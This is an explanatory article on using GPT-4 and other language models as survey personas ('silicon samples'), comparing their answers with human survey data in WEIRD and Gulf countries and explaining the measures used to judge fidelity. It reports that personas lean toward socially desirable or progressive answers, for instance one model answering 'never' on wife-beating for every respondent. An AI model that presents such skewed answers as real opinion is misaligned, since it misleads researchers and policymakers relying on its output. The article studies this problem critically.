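# Progressive and socially desirable skew in GPT-4 survey personas, and its effect on non-WEIRD populations

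## What is a survey persona, and who counts as WEIRD?

A survey persona is a short description of a person (age, sex, education, country and so on) that a researcher gives to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with instructions to answer survey questions as that person would. If the model's answers stand in for those of a human participant, the persona is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of synthetic respondents is called a silicon sample. The main attraction is saving time, since recruiting a few hundred people can take weeks or months. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) lists uses that range from testing question wordings before a real survey to replacing the human sample entirely. Replacing the sample requires nearly everything about the results to be right, while a pilot study needs only the correct direction of an effect.

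Studies have reported that GPT-4 personas tend to give more progressive (liberal or reformist) answers than the people they represent, and often better-informed or more virtuous ones. The personas also match people's answers less closely outside societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). The main study to compare such societies found that the progressive skew was weaker where the personas were less accurate.

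### How a persona survey works

The starting point is usually a survey that real people have already answered. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, used the American part of the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of values. From each respondent's record they took eight traits: sex, age, education, employment status, occupational group, income level, religion and ethnicity. A program wrote these into a fixed template, added one question with its answer options, and sent the result to the model. With invented details, such a prompt reads roughly like this:

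> You are taking part in a survey. You are a woman, 43 years old ...

The model might return "2". The program stores the number and goes on to the next question, then to the next respondent. Taday Morocho and colleagues put 31 questions to more than 2,300 personas in this way. Each persona was based on a real person who had answered the same questions, so a researcher can compare the human and model answers one by one, or compare the averages and spread of the two groups.

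Small choices in the prompt can greatly affect a persona's answers. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, built personas from 685 respondents in each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and asked them 42 questions. Telling the model to be the person or to predict the person's answers made no detectable difference in the one model that allowed a fair test, but the answer scale did. Most prompts gave only a range of digits, and on 10 of the 13 questions whose numbers run against the direction of the wording, the model ranked the countries backwards. One of the worst cases was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. When Wang named the two ends of the scale in words, the gap between these questions and the others closed. An apparent lean in a persona's attitudes can therefore come from the model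 misreading the scale.

The World Values Survey is the most common source of the human answers. Researchers have run it in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, reached more than 80,000 people in 64 countries and societies, according to the International Household Survey Network's catalog. The survey's documentation for that wave sets a target of 1,200 adults in most countries and 1,000 in those with fewer than 2 million people. An eighth wave began in January 2024. People contradict themselves, and some choose the answer that makes them look good over the accurate one, so errors in the human answers may explain part of any gap between them and the personas' answers.

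### Silicon samples and algorithmic fidelity

The practice took its name and much of its method from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), which used GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4. Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model trained on text by many kinds of people has many different biases, rather than the single bias most people talked about at the time, and that a suitable description can elicit the bias of a given group. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups.

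Argyle and colleagues set four minimum criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones, and should be able to infer from a response what sort of person the prompt described. The response should follow naturally from the prompt in form and content. The links between traits, opinions and behavior should match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria, and asked for repeated support across data sources and groups.

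Their method also dealt with an obvious difficulty, which is that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country. Suppose V is a vote and B is a backstory, their word for the description of a person. The overall vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

where the sum runs over all backstories. The model's training text gives the wrong P(B), the mix of people. So Argyle and colleagues took the backstories from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters, which puts the mix right. The other term, P(V | B), is how a person of a given kind votes, and it still comes from the model. This matters for everything that follows. If a model makes every kind of person somewhat too progressive, a perfectly representative set of backstories will carry the whole skew into the result.

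GPT-3 predicted American voting well. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the survey's respondents, 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020. It underestimated the Republican vote in the first two elections and overestimated it in the third, so it had no consistent lean to the left. Its predictions of individual votes were correct for 97% of strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of independents. This pattern is less impressive than the overall averages, because the backstories included party and ideology, which already revealed much of the answer. In a separate test, human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the word lists that were by people and 61.2% of those that were by GPT-3.

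Argyle and colleagues did not claim that a persona reproduces a particular individual, and they wrote that anyone using the method must first check its fidelity for the topic and groups at hand. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found good matches on some outcomes but distorted groups and cross-cultural errors on others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and still found meaningful differences between its silicon samples and human ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran 37 language models on the profiles of Lithuanian employees, and the best did about as well as a simple statistical model they had fitted to other respondents' answers.

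### How a model like GPT-4 is made

Developers build such a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. For instance, it learns that "Can you eat" is more likely to be followed by "bananas" than by "home". A persona works the same way, because the description at the top of the prompt changes how likely each answer is. The version of GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used had gone through only pre-training.

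In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on judgments of which replies people prefer, until it follows instructions and behaves like a helpful assistant. GPT-4 went through both stages, so a good result for GPT-3 may not hold for GPT-4.

There is some direct evidence that post-trained models have trouble simulating a population. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which the correct split between two answers was 70 to 30. The model described the split correctly, but when the researchers asked it for one answer at a time, as persona surveys normally do, it gave the same answer in all 200 calls.

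### What WEIRD means and what it hides

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label WEIRD in *The Weirdest People in the World?* to criticize their own field. They cited a count of the participants in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of these participants, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. The samples largely reflected where the researchers worked, as 99% of first authors were at Western universities. Many researchers studied whoever was nearby, and in the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates in psychology courses.

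Relying on Western participants is a problem because responses differ between societies, and Henrich and colleagues collected evidence that Westerners are often at the far end of the range. Even the strength of a familiar optical illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, varies from one society to another. Sampling has not improved much since. Henrich's encyclopedia entry *WEIRD* (2024) puts the share of experimental participants from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries at over 90%.

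The label works less well as a way of sorting countries. Henrich compares a split into WEIRD and non-WEIRD to dividing nature into "penguins" and "non-penguins", which would group cobras with robins. Henrich also warns against ranking societies on a single scale from more to less WEIRD. A country can have some of the five traits without the others: Saudi Arabia is rich but neither Western nor democratic, while Japan has every trait except being Western. Ghai, in *It’s time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, makes a similar objection on behalf of the people lumped together as non-WEIRD. So it is safer to treat WEIRD as shorthand for several differences of degree, and to name the country wherever possible.

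People within a country also differ. Henrich and colleagues describe research in which college-educated Americans judged moral questions almost entirely by individual rights and harm, whereas Americans without a college education also appealed to community and to the sacred, as people in much of the world do. A persona described only as "American" could belong to either group.

How well language models represent a population also does not depend only on whether it is WEIRD. Tsai, Chan, Hsiao and their coauthors found that models leaned toward the values of WEIRD populations but also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. We therefore cannot generalize a result from two Gulf states to Nigeria or Peru.

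### Answers as itself and answers as a persona

Many studies of cultural or political bias put survey questions to a chatbot without giving it a persona, so their results concern the model's default answers. Henrich describes one such comparison, in which ChatGPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, New Zealand and Germany and unlike those of people in Africa and the Middle East. Researchers would have to test separately how ChatGPT answers in the role of, for example, a Saudi nurse.

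Taday Morocho and colleagues asked two models the same survey questions with and without a persona of eight traits. Qwen3-4B picked the respondent's actual answer 39.1% of the time without the persona and 39.8% with it. Llama-2-13B went from 37.0% to 36.6%. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. The eight traits barely changed accuracy, although both models were small and all the respondents were American.

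In Wang's European data, adding the name of the country to personas that gave only sex, age and birth year raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03, which is effectively no relationship, to 0.52. Within each country, though, the full personas' answers barely correlated with those of the individuals they stood for. The median correlation was at most 0.028, compared with 0.210 for a simple statistical prediction from five demographic traits.

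A model's liberal default does not prove that its personas are too liberal. If prompted to answer as an elderly conservative farmer, the model might keep some of its liberal lean, lose it, or exaggerate the farmer's conservatism.

### Three claims to keep apart

The debate over GPT-4 personas involves three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- Personas give more progressive answers than the people they represent.
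- Personas are less accurate for populations outside WEIRD societies.
- The progressive lean is larger outside WEIRD societies.

The last does not follow from the other two. In an invented example, people in each of two countries average 2, 3 and 4 on three five-point questions, where 5 is the most progressive answer. In the first country the personas average 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so they are half a point too progressive on every question but get the pattern exactly right. In the second they average 4, 3 and 2.3, so they lean progressive by only a tenth of a point overall but get the pattern backwards. The personas are much less accurate in the second country, even though their lean is much smaller there.

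*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4 personas with people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women in the labor force. On average, the personas' answers were reasonably similar to people's in all three countries, though they leaned progressive in each. In the two Gulf states, the personas' answers tended to correlate less well with human answers than in the United States, but the progressive lean was weaker.

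## How is the gap between personas and real people measured?

One of the two Gulf results in *Beyond WEIRD* is based on a correlation across all the questions, and the other on the direction in which the personas' answers differ from real people's. Researchers also use several other measures, and a set of personas can do well on one and fail badly on another.

### Six measures and what each one misses

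Suppose n people and the n personas modeled on them answer the same questions. For a given question, h is a person's answer and p is the matching persona's answer. H and P are the mean answers of the people and the personas, and σ_h and σ_p are the corresponding standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread around their mean.

The correlation of item means compares the pattern of answers across questions:

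r = corr(H, P), taken over all the questions.

The correlation is 1 if the personas' means rise and fall exactly in step with the human means from one question to the next, even if every persona answer is a point too high. It can also be high simply because some questions get similar answers almost everywhere. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested 16 models on World Values Survey (WVS) answers from 12 countries. When asked how important family is, the models picked the respondent's exact answer about 88% to 90% of the time, which requires very little knowledge of the respondent's country.

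Signed bias keeps the direction of the error:

b = P − H.

To interpret b as a progressive lean, a researcher has to decide which end of each scale is progressive and flip the sign where necessary. Four-point and ten-point questions also need a common scale before anyone averages them. The main weakness of signed bias is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, describe synthetic samples that came within four percentage points of the real totals on common political questions, but only because larger errors in the subgroups offset each other. (Their publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in this result.)

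Mean absolute error prevents this cancellation by dropping the sign:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |p − h|.

Mean absolute error doesn't show whether the personas are too progressive or too conservative, because it ignores the direction of each error. The term is also used for two different calculations. A researcher can average the absolute differences between each persona's answer and the matching person's answer, or calculate |P − H| for each question, where P and H are the mean answers of the personas and the people, and average the results. The second method usually gives a much smaller number because individual errors cancel within each mean.

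Exact-match accuracy is the share of personas for which p = h. It treats a miss by one point the same as a miss by nine. It can also be high for a model that has learned nothing about individuals. GPT-4o, a later model in OpenAI's GPT-4 line, matched 52.8% of the answers in Ziaei's test. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6%, and using the most common answer in each person's country would have matched 63.2%, more than any of the 16 models achieved.

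The Wasserstein distance compares the two full distributions of answers. For a scale from 1 to K,

W = Σ |F_p(k) − F_h(k)|, summed over k = 1, …, K − 1,

where F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. The result is the average number of scale points by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. W is never smaller than the size of the signed bias, and the two are equal if all the answers have to move in the same direction. However, W does not depend on who gave which answer. If the rich personas gave the poor respondents' answers and vice versa, W for the whole sample could still be 0.

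Dispersion retention is the ratio of the two standard deviations:

σ_p / σ_h.

A ratio of 0.5 means that the personas' answers have half the spread of the human answers, or a quarter of the variance. The ratio does not measure where the answers are centered, so personas can have the right spread around the wrong mean. A high ratio can also result from noise. In Ziaei's test, the only model with more overall spread than the humans was a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pre-trained. Its ratio was 1.22, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o.

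Even a perfect model has to trade off accuracy on individuals against a realistic spread of answers. Suppose 70% of the people who fit a description would answer yes to a question. A model that always answers yes for them is right 70% of the time but shows no disagreement among them. A model that answers yes at random 70% of the time reproduces the disagreement but matches the individual only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The first model is better for predicting individuals, and the second is better for simulating a population.

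Ziaei estimated how much spread an ideal predictor would keep by giving each persona the average answer of all the people who fit its description. The figure averaged 0.31, because the traits in the descriptions explain only about a tenth of the variation in answers. A value well below 1 therefore does not prove that a model has misrepresented its personas, but a value below 0.31 suggests that it has removed differences that the descriptions support.

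### A worked example: may a man beat his wife?

One of Ziaei's questions was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Each persona was a description of about 60 words that gave the respondent's age, sex, country and religion, and how traditional, trusting and active in the community they were.

GPT-4o answered 1 for everyone. So did a version of Tulu 3, an open model, that Ziaei had fine-tuned (trained further) on real answers to other WVS questions. Tulu gave the same answer 1,544 times across 11 countries. Ziaei gives the human means and standard deviations for three of the countries, and the other figures follow from them:

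| Country | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Persona mean | Signed bias | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 3.44 | 2.95 | 1 | −2.44 | 2.44 | 0 |
| Bangladesh | 2.31 | 1.73 | 1 | −1.31 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Nigeria | 2.23 | 1.99 | 1 | −1.23 | 1.23 | 0 |

In Kenya, the signed bias is 1 − 3.44 = −2.44, more than a quarter of the length of the scale. The Wasserstein distance and the mean absolute error are both 2.44, because every persona answer is at the bottom of the scale and no real answer can be lower. Dispersion retention is 0/2.95 = 0, compared with 0.29 for Ziaei's ideal predictor on this question.

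By exact-match accuracy, however, this was one of GPT-4o's best questions, matching 79.0% of respondents, because most people in most of the countries answered 1. Accuracy must have been much lower in Kenya, at most 59%. If we subtract 1 from every answer, so that "never" becomes 0, the share of people above 0 must be at least the square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares. For Kenya this is 2.44² / (2.44² + 2.95²), or 0.41, so at least 41% of the Kenyan respondents chose something other than 1.

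The correlation across questions might not reveal the problem either. Suppose that Kenyans also answered five other ten-point questions, with invented means of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and that the personas matched all five means exactly. With the question about wife-beating included, where the human mean is 3.44 and the persona mean is 1, the correlation is 0.97. It is this high because both groups rated that question lowest, and the size of the gap between them hardly affects it. The average signed bias over the six questions is only −0.41. The correlation would still be 0.97 if the personas had the same means but all gave identical answers to each question.

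These numbers don't show why the models answered 1, because on this question 1 is the progressive answer, the socially desirable answer and the most common answer worldwide. Ziaei attributes the result to models learning the socially desirable answer, but a model that just repeated the most common answer would produce the same figures.

### Why matching every question is not enough

Suppose half of a population supports stricter policing and opposes higher taxes, while the other half holds the opposite views. If each persona answers the two questions independently, the totals for each question can be exactly right, but half of the personas will hold combinations of views that nobody in the population holds. Any study that used these personas to learn how opinions go together would be wrong.

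Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found a case like this in models that answered 143 WVS questions without a persona. Libovický put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between model and human means. The same calculation gives 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The best setup was a Mistral model that reasoned before answering, with answers sampled at random from its probable outputs. Its average squared difference from the American means was 0.022, about as close as Western countries are to each other.

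Libovický then compared the correlations between questions. By this measure, human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, but the same Mistral setup was 1.62 from Americans. The model's answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's answers are. The average fit also worsened when the model always gave its most probable output, with the squared difference rising from 0.022 to 0.188.

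In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on personas, using 193 WVS questions and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. A small model, Phi-3 Mini, answered each question 500 times as a member of each group. They compared these personas with OpinionGPT, versions of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group.

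For every pair of questions that had an ordered scale, Williams and colleagues calculated how the groups' mean answers moved together. For example, groups that care more about religion may also be less accepting of divorce. This gives one list of correlations for humans and another for the model, and the score is the correlation between the two lists:

ρ = corr(C_human, C_model), taken over all pairs of questions.

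The personas and OpinionGPT both matched the links between questions in the human data poorly. The personas scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT scored 0.090, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.999. When the questions were combined into 12 topics, the personas scored 0.240 and OpinionGPT scored −0.018, or no relationship. OpinionGPT did worse on these links even though it was usually closer to the human answers on individual questions. These results come from one small model, and each correlation uses only ten group averages, so the exact scores may not apply to GPT-4.

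Another limitation of the score is that it does not change if someone shuffles the answers to each question among the members of a group, as Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) proved in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. Shuffling preserves every group average but breaks up each person's set of answers. In their data, a simple program that drew each answer separately from the group's real distribution scored 0.994, almost the same as two halves of the human sample.

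Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compared whole respondents. They took 100 questions from the American part of the WVS and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), and divided the people into hundreds of groups by up to eight traits. For each group, six models generated 100 personas, with a few of a persona's earlier answers included in each new prompt. The researchers then looked for the persona whose full set of answers was closest to each real person's. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is

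RCG = d₉₅(person to nearest persona) / d₉₅(person to nearest other person),

where d₉₅ is the distance that 95% of people fall within. A value of 1 means that the personas cover the population as well as another sample of real people would. Higher values mean that some people have no persona like them.

| What stood in for the real respondents | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
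| Copula (a statistical model of each question and of the links between pairs of questions) | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Separate random draws for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Personas, after correcting the totals for each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Personas, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The personas did worse than random draws that ignored all links between answers. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers fitted the statistical methods to the same people whose answers they were trying to match, whereas the language models were given only a few traits. In the more informative fourth row, Kumagae and Kaneko gave the personas exactly the right totals for each question, and a large part of the gap remained. Generating more personas did not close it either. With 10,000 personas for every 100 people, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to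 1.13.

Some models produced personas that clustered around typical people and left out unusual ones. On the ANES, others produced personas unlike anyone in the sample. Larger models and longer answer histories helped in most cases, but no setting did better than the copula. All the respondents were American, so the size of the gap in Kenya or Saudi Arabia is unknown.

### What goes wrong in an actual analysis

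These differences matter most if they change a study's conclusions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this with a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about their work performance, work engagement and attitudes toward change. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and scored the models' answers from 0 to 1. A quarter of the score came from the distribution of answers to each question and a quarter from the correlations between questions. The rest depended on whether answers to related questions agreed, on differences between groups, and on whether the data supported the original study's main finding, which was that employees with better attitudes toward change were more engaged and that engaged employees rated their own performance more highly.

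The best model scored 0.81. A copula fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, which is about the most a perfect simulation could achieve. Whether the model or the copula scores higher depends on how the parts of the score are weighted. Despite the best model's high score, a simple classifier could distinguish every model's personas from humans almost perfectly. A persona's answers also varied less from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19 for humans.

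The personas usually got the direction of an effect right. All 37 models correctly gave managers higher overall scores than other employees, and 36 reproduced the link from attitudes through engagement to performance. But they exaggerated the strength of that link, with a median of 0.42 compared with 0.16 in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven similar links that the human data did not support. Four were statistically significant in the models' combined answers, so a researcher using personas to look for new relationships would have found all four.

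The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, and tested it on employees whose answers weren't used to fit it. A formula fitted to real people explained 28% of the variation in performance. For 20 of the 37 models, a formula fitted to the personas did worse than guessing the average for everyone, though four models matched the human result.

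Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, extended this kind of test to American attitudes, using 28 models and 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. Among other things, they measured how much of the variation in people's answers a single underlying dimension can explain. If personas are too consistent, a study that uses them could find the public more ideologically divided than it is.

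### How good is the human benchmark?

All of these measures treat the human answers as correct, but different surveys can produce very different results for the same population. In Afrobarometer's *Kenyans oppose the use of physical discipline against women* (2022), 81% of Kenyans said that it is "never justified" for a man to physically discipline his wife. In an earlier Afrobarometer survey that asked about a man beating his wife, 77.7% answered never, 17.2% sometimes and 3.8% always, based on the unweighted counts in the World Bank's *Justified for men to beat their wives*. In the WVS, as calculated above, at most 59% of Kenyans can have chosen "never". The WVS's ten-point scale may explain part of the difference, since it lets people choose a 2 or a 3, while Afrobarometer offered nothing between "never" and "sometimes".

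Kenya's Demographic and Health Survey asked the question differently. It listed eight circumstances, such as a wife burning food, neglecting the children or being unfaithful, and asked whether each would justify a beating. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Campaign To Stop Domestic Violence in Kenya* (2024), 43% of women and 35% of men aged 15 to 49 accepted wife-beating. These totals appear to count anyone who agreed with at least one circumstance. In the breakdown in Citizen Digital's *43% of women in Kenya believe that a husband is justified*, agreement among women was highest for unfaithfulness, at 34%, and only 6% for burned food.

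Personas that always reject wife-beating would agree with 81% of Kenyans in one survey, at most 59% in another, and about 57% of women in a third. Women were more opposed than men in Afrobarometer's survey (88% compared with 75%) but more accepting than men in the health survey. The same personas could therefore seem to represent Kenyan women well or badly, depending on the benchmark.

On sensitive subjects, the respondents' wish to look good adds to the problem. As Libovický notes, WVS interviewers question people and record their answers, so a respondent has to tell a stranger that wife-beating is acceptable. If T is the average of people's real views, the signed bias splits into two parts:

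P − H = (P − T) − (H − T).

The measured gap is the personas' error about what people think minus the respondents' own distortion. If both lean equally toward the socially desirable answer, the measured gap is zero. If some Kenyans hid their approval of wife-beating, the real gap is larger than 2.44 points, and if some exaggerated their approval to fit local norms, it is smaller. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė faced the same problem with self-rated work performance, where they could not separate the models' upward bias from the employees' own. The right benchmark also depends on the purpose, because a persona should reproduce the distortion if it replaces a survey respondent but not if it helps a government understand its citizens.

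Online surveys avoid an interviewer's influence, but they reach only people who have internet access and choose to take part. In countries where access is uneven, these people are likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population. If they are also more progressive, a progressive persona will seem more accurate than it is. Some may use a chatbot to fill in the survey, which would make the human answers look more like the personas'. The 263 Lithuanian employees answered online in March and April 2020, around the start of the country's first COVID-19 lockdown, and 76% of them were women. Their answers are a reasonable test of whether a model can simulate that group, but a poor guide to Lithuanian workers in general.

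Translation affects the answers of both personas and real people. Ziaei wrote every prompt in English, although many respondents had answered in other languages. Williams and colleagues also used only English. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched their questionnaire from Lithuanian to English, the models' average answer to a question moved by 0.26 points, about five times as much as when they repeated the same test. The questions may also fit some societies better than others. Williams and colleagues point out that the WVS grew out of a European values project and that its questions still reflect Western assumptions about which values matter.

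## What did GPT-4 personas get wrong in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the UAE?

Pujen Shrestha, Dario Krpan and four colleagues ran a new survey for *Beyond WEIRD* in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), then put the same questions to GPT-4. No earlier study of synthetic respondents had included either Gulf state. The Ideation Center, the Middle East think tank of Strategy&, a consultancy in the PwC network, paid for the study. The team also described the work for policymakers in Strategy&'s *Generative AI to augment behavioral research* (2025).

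Each persona matched one human participant on age, gender, nationality, education, employment status and other traits, including some psychological ones. In each of the three domains (sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment), the researchers asked about attitudes, for instance toward protecting the environment or promoting gender equality at work. They also described hypothetical situations and asked whether the respondent or a character would donate to offset carbon emissions, save money or spend it, or return to work after having children. They tested several interventions meant to change the answers to these hypothetical questions. Altogether, they compared people and personas on 43 variables.

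### How closely the averages matched

The correlation between the average human and persona answers across the 43 variables was highest in the United States:

| Country | Correlation of item means |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.86 |
| UAE | 0.75 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.65 |

The researchers called all three correlations strong, following a common rule of thumb in psychology that sets the threshold at 0.50. That threshold is low for judging whether personas can replace a survey. At 0.50, the personas' averages would account for only a quarter of the variation in the human averages across questions. They actually accounted for about 74% in the United States, 56% in the UAE and 42% in Saudi Arabia.

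The correlations are also fairly uncertain because they are based on only 43 variables. If we treat the variables as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.75 to 0.92 for the United States, 0.58 to 0.86 for the UAE and 0.43 to 0.80 for Saudi Arabia. The correlation is probably higher for the United States than for Saudi Arabia, but the UAE's could plausibly equal either. Many of the questions covered the same topics, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

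The correlation can be lower in one country than another even when the errors are the same size. Suppose the personas' average on each question equals the human average plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The correlation will be about 0.86 if the human averages have a standard deviation of 1 point across questions, but about 0.64 if that standard deviation is half a point. Some of the gap could therefore arise because Saudi answers differed less from question to question, but the published summary of the results doesn't show whether they did.

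The researchers assessed the errors separately, as "precision", which they rated medium. GPT-4 usually predicted correctly whether people felt positively about a topic, but it was less reliable at predicting how positively they felt. The researchers therefore recommended personas for early tests of a policy in the Gulf, and human participants for the later stages, when a government needs to know the size of the policy's effect on the population.

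### Which way the personas erred

Shrestha and colleagues called a bias positive if GPT-4 overestimated people's support for a policy or their financial literacy, and negative if it underestimated them. The *Beyond WEIRD* abstract describes a positive bias in all three countries that was weaker in the Gulf, so that bias covers financial literacy as well as progressive views.

Strategy&'s report breaks the result down by domain, although it gives the direction of the bias and not its size:

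| Domain | United States | Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Personas more supportive than people | Personas less supportive than people |
| Financial literacy | Positive bias | Bias less positive than in the United States |
| Women's employment | Positive bias | Closest to the American result |

The report ranks the difference between the countries as largest for sustainability and second largest for financial literacy, so the last entry follows by elimination. On sustainability, American personas were more willing than Americans to pay higher prices to protect the environment, whereas in the Gulf, people were more supportive than their personas. This ranking is surprising, because if GPT-4 projected American liberal views onto Saudis, one would probably expect the biggest effect in questions about working women.

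A progressive tendency in all three countries is consistent with a reversal in Saudi Arabia and the UAE if the abstract describes all the variables together and the reversal concerns only sustainability. With invented numbers, suppose that the average bias in the United States is +0.5 points for sustainability, +0.4 for financial literacy and +0.3 for women's employment, while in the Gulf it is −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2. If the domains count equally, the overall bias is +0.4 in the United States and +0.1 in the Gulf, so it is still progressive in the Gulf despite the negative value for sustainability.

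The same reading explains why the summary of Strategy&'s report describes "higher levels of negative bias" in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The levels are higher than in the United States, but negative errors didn't necessarily outweigh positive ones within the Gulf. It is less clear how firmly the reversal holds in the UAE, because the report's results section describes it in both Gulf states but its recommendations mention only Saudi Arabia.

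If sustainability pulled the Gulf average down, the remaining positive bias must have come from financial literacy, women's employment or both. Personas that overstate support for mothers returning to work are too liberal, but overstating knowledge of saving is an error about competence and has little to do with being progressive. The published summary does not report the two topics separately, so the Gulf bias may be less political than "progressive" suggests.

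The weaker correlations therefore don't show that the progressive lean was strongest in the Gulf. Only the American personas had a pro-sustainability bias, so a chapter by Antonio Hanna-Amodio and colleagues in *The Behavioral Economics Guide 2025* (Samson, 2025) is wrong to say the study found a "general pro-sustainability bias".

The chapter's own results suggest that the direction of error in the UAE varies from one environmental question to another. Hanna-Amodio and colleagues, who work for the UAE government's Behavioral Science Group, used Falcon 180B, an open model developed in the UAE, to build personas from the records of 7,652 people in nationally representative government surveys. The personas were more supportive of a ban on single-use plastic bags than real residents were, and in one comparison they expressed stronger belief in climate change. But fewer personas than residents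 were willing to make major changes to their lives because of it. Falcon may differ from GPT-4, so these results neither confirm nor refute the reversal, but they do make it risky to summarize a whole domain from a few questions.

Shrestha and colleagues suggested that the sign may have reversed because GPT-4 picked up Western stereotypes about the Gulf from its training data, though other explanations are possible.

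### Could the personas predict the effect of an intervention?

The interventions' effects on people and personas generally fell in the same size category (small, medium or large). However, GPT-4 could not reliably predict which interventions would have a statistically significant effect on people.

These two results are compatible because an effect's size and its statistical significance differ. Suppose an intervention group and a control group each have 200 members, and the intervention shifts people's answers by 0.18 standard deviations and the personas' by 0.21. Both effects are small. But the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the intervention did nothing, is about 0.07 for the people and 0.04 for the personas, so only the personas' effect is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

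Effect sizes in standard deviations can also mislead when personas vary less than people. If an intervention raises every answer by 0.2 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations for people whose answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, but 0.4 for personas whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. Two effects that match in standard deviations may also be quite different in points.

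Strategy&'s report also says that the effects did not differ significantly between people and personas, and gives this as a reason to use GPT-4 in pilot studies. But a small study can miss a real difference, and the report does not include the sample sizes.

The match on attitudes also doesn't show that the simulated effects of the interventions are accurate. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, each of whom had seen one of 11 interventions or none. Three small language models, including GPT-4o-mini, received each participant's profile and the text of any intervention. Their predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for simple regression models fitted to human data. But their estimates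 of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the error of the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

This was partly because the models linked beliefs to actions too closely. The experiment measured action by how much work participants did to have trees planted, and people's belief in climate change barely predicted this (a correlation of 0.11). For GPT-4o-mini's personas, the correlation was 0.39. *Beyond WEIRD* used hypothetical, self-reported behavior, which is closer to an attitude and probably easier for a model to predict than real effort.

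In the UAE government's test, Falcon was better at ranking interventions than at estimating their effects. Hanna-Amodio and colleagues simulated two earlier online experiments, one of which had tested messages to reduce air conditioning use with 4,577 residents. Across both experiments, the personas correctly identified the best and worst treatments for three of four outcomes. For the fourth, the treatment they ranked highest had done worst with real people. They overestimated the effects for all four outcomes, often by a large margin.

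Human experts did not necessarily do better. Five behavioral scientists and policymakers predicted the results of the air-conditioning experiment beforehand, and none chose the most effective message. Three expected a warning about dry skin and colds to work best, but it was the least effective. The personas correctly identified the top three messages. One experiment with five forecasters is weak evidence that personas have an advantage, but expert guesses are the realistic alternative when a government decides which messages to test.

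### Richer descriptions did not help

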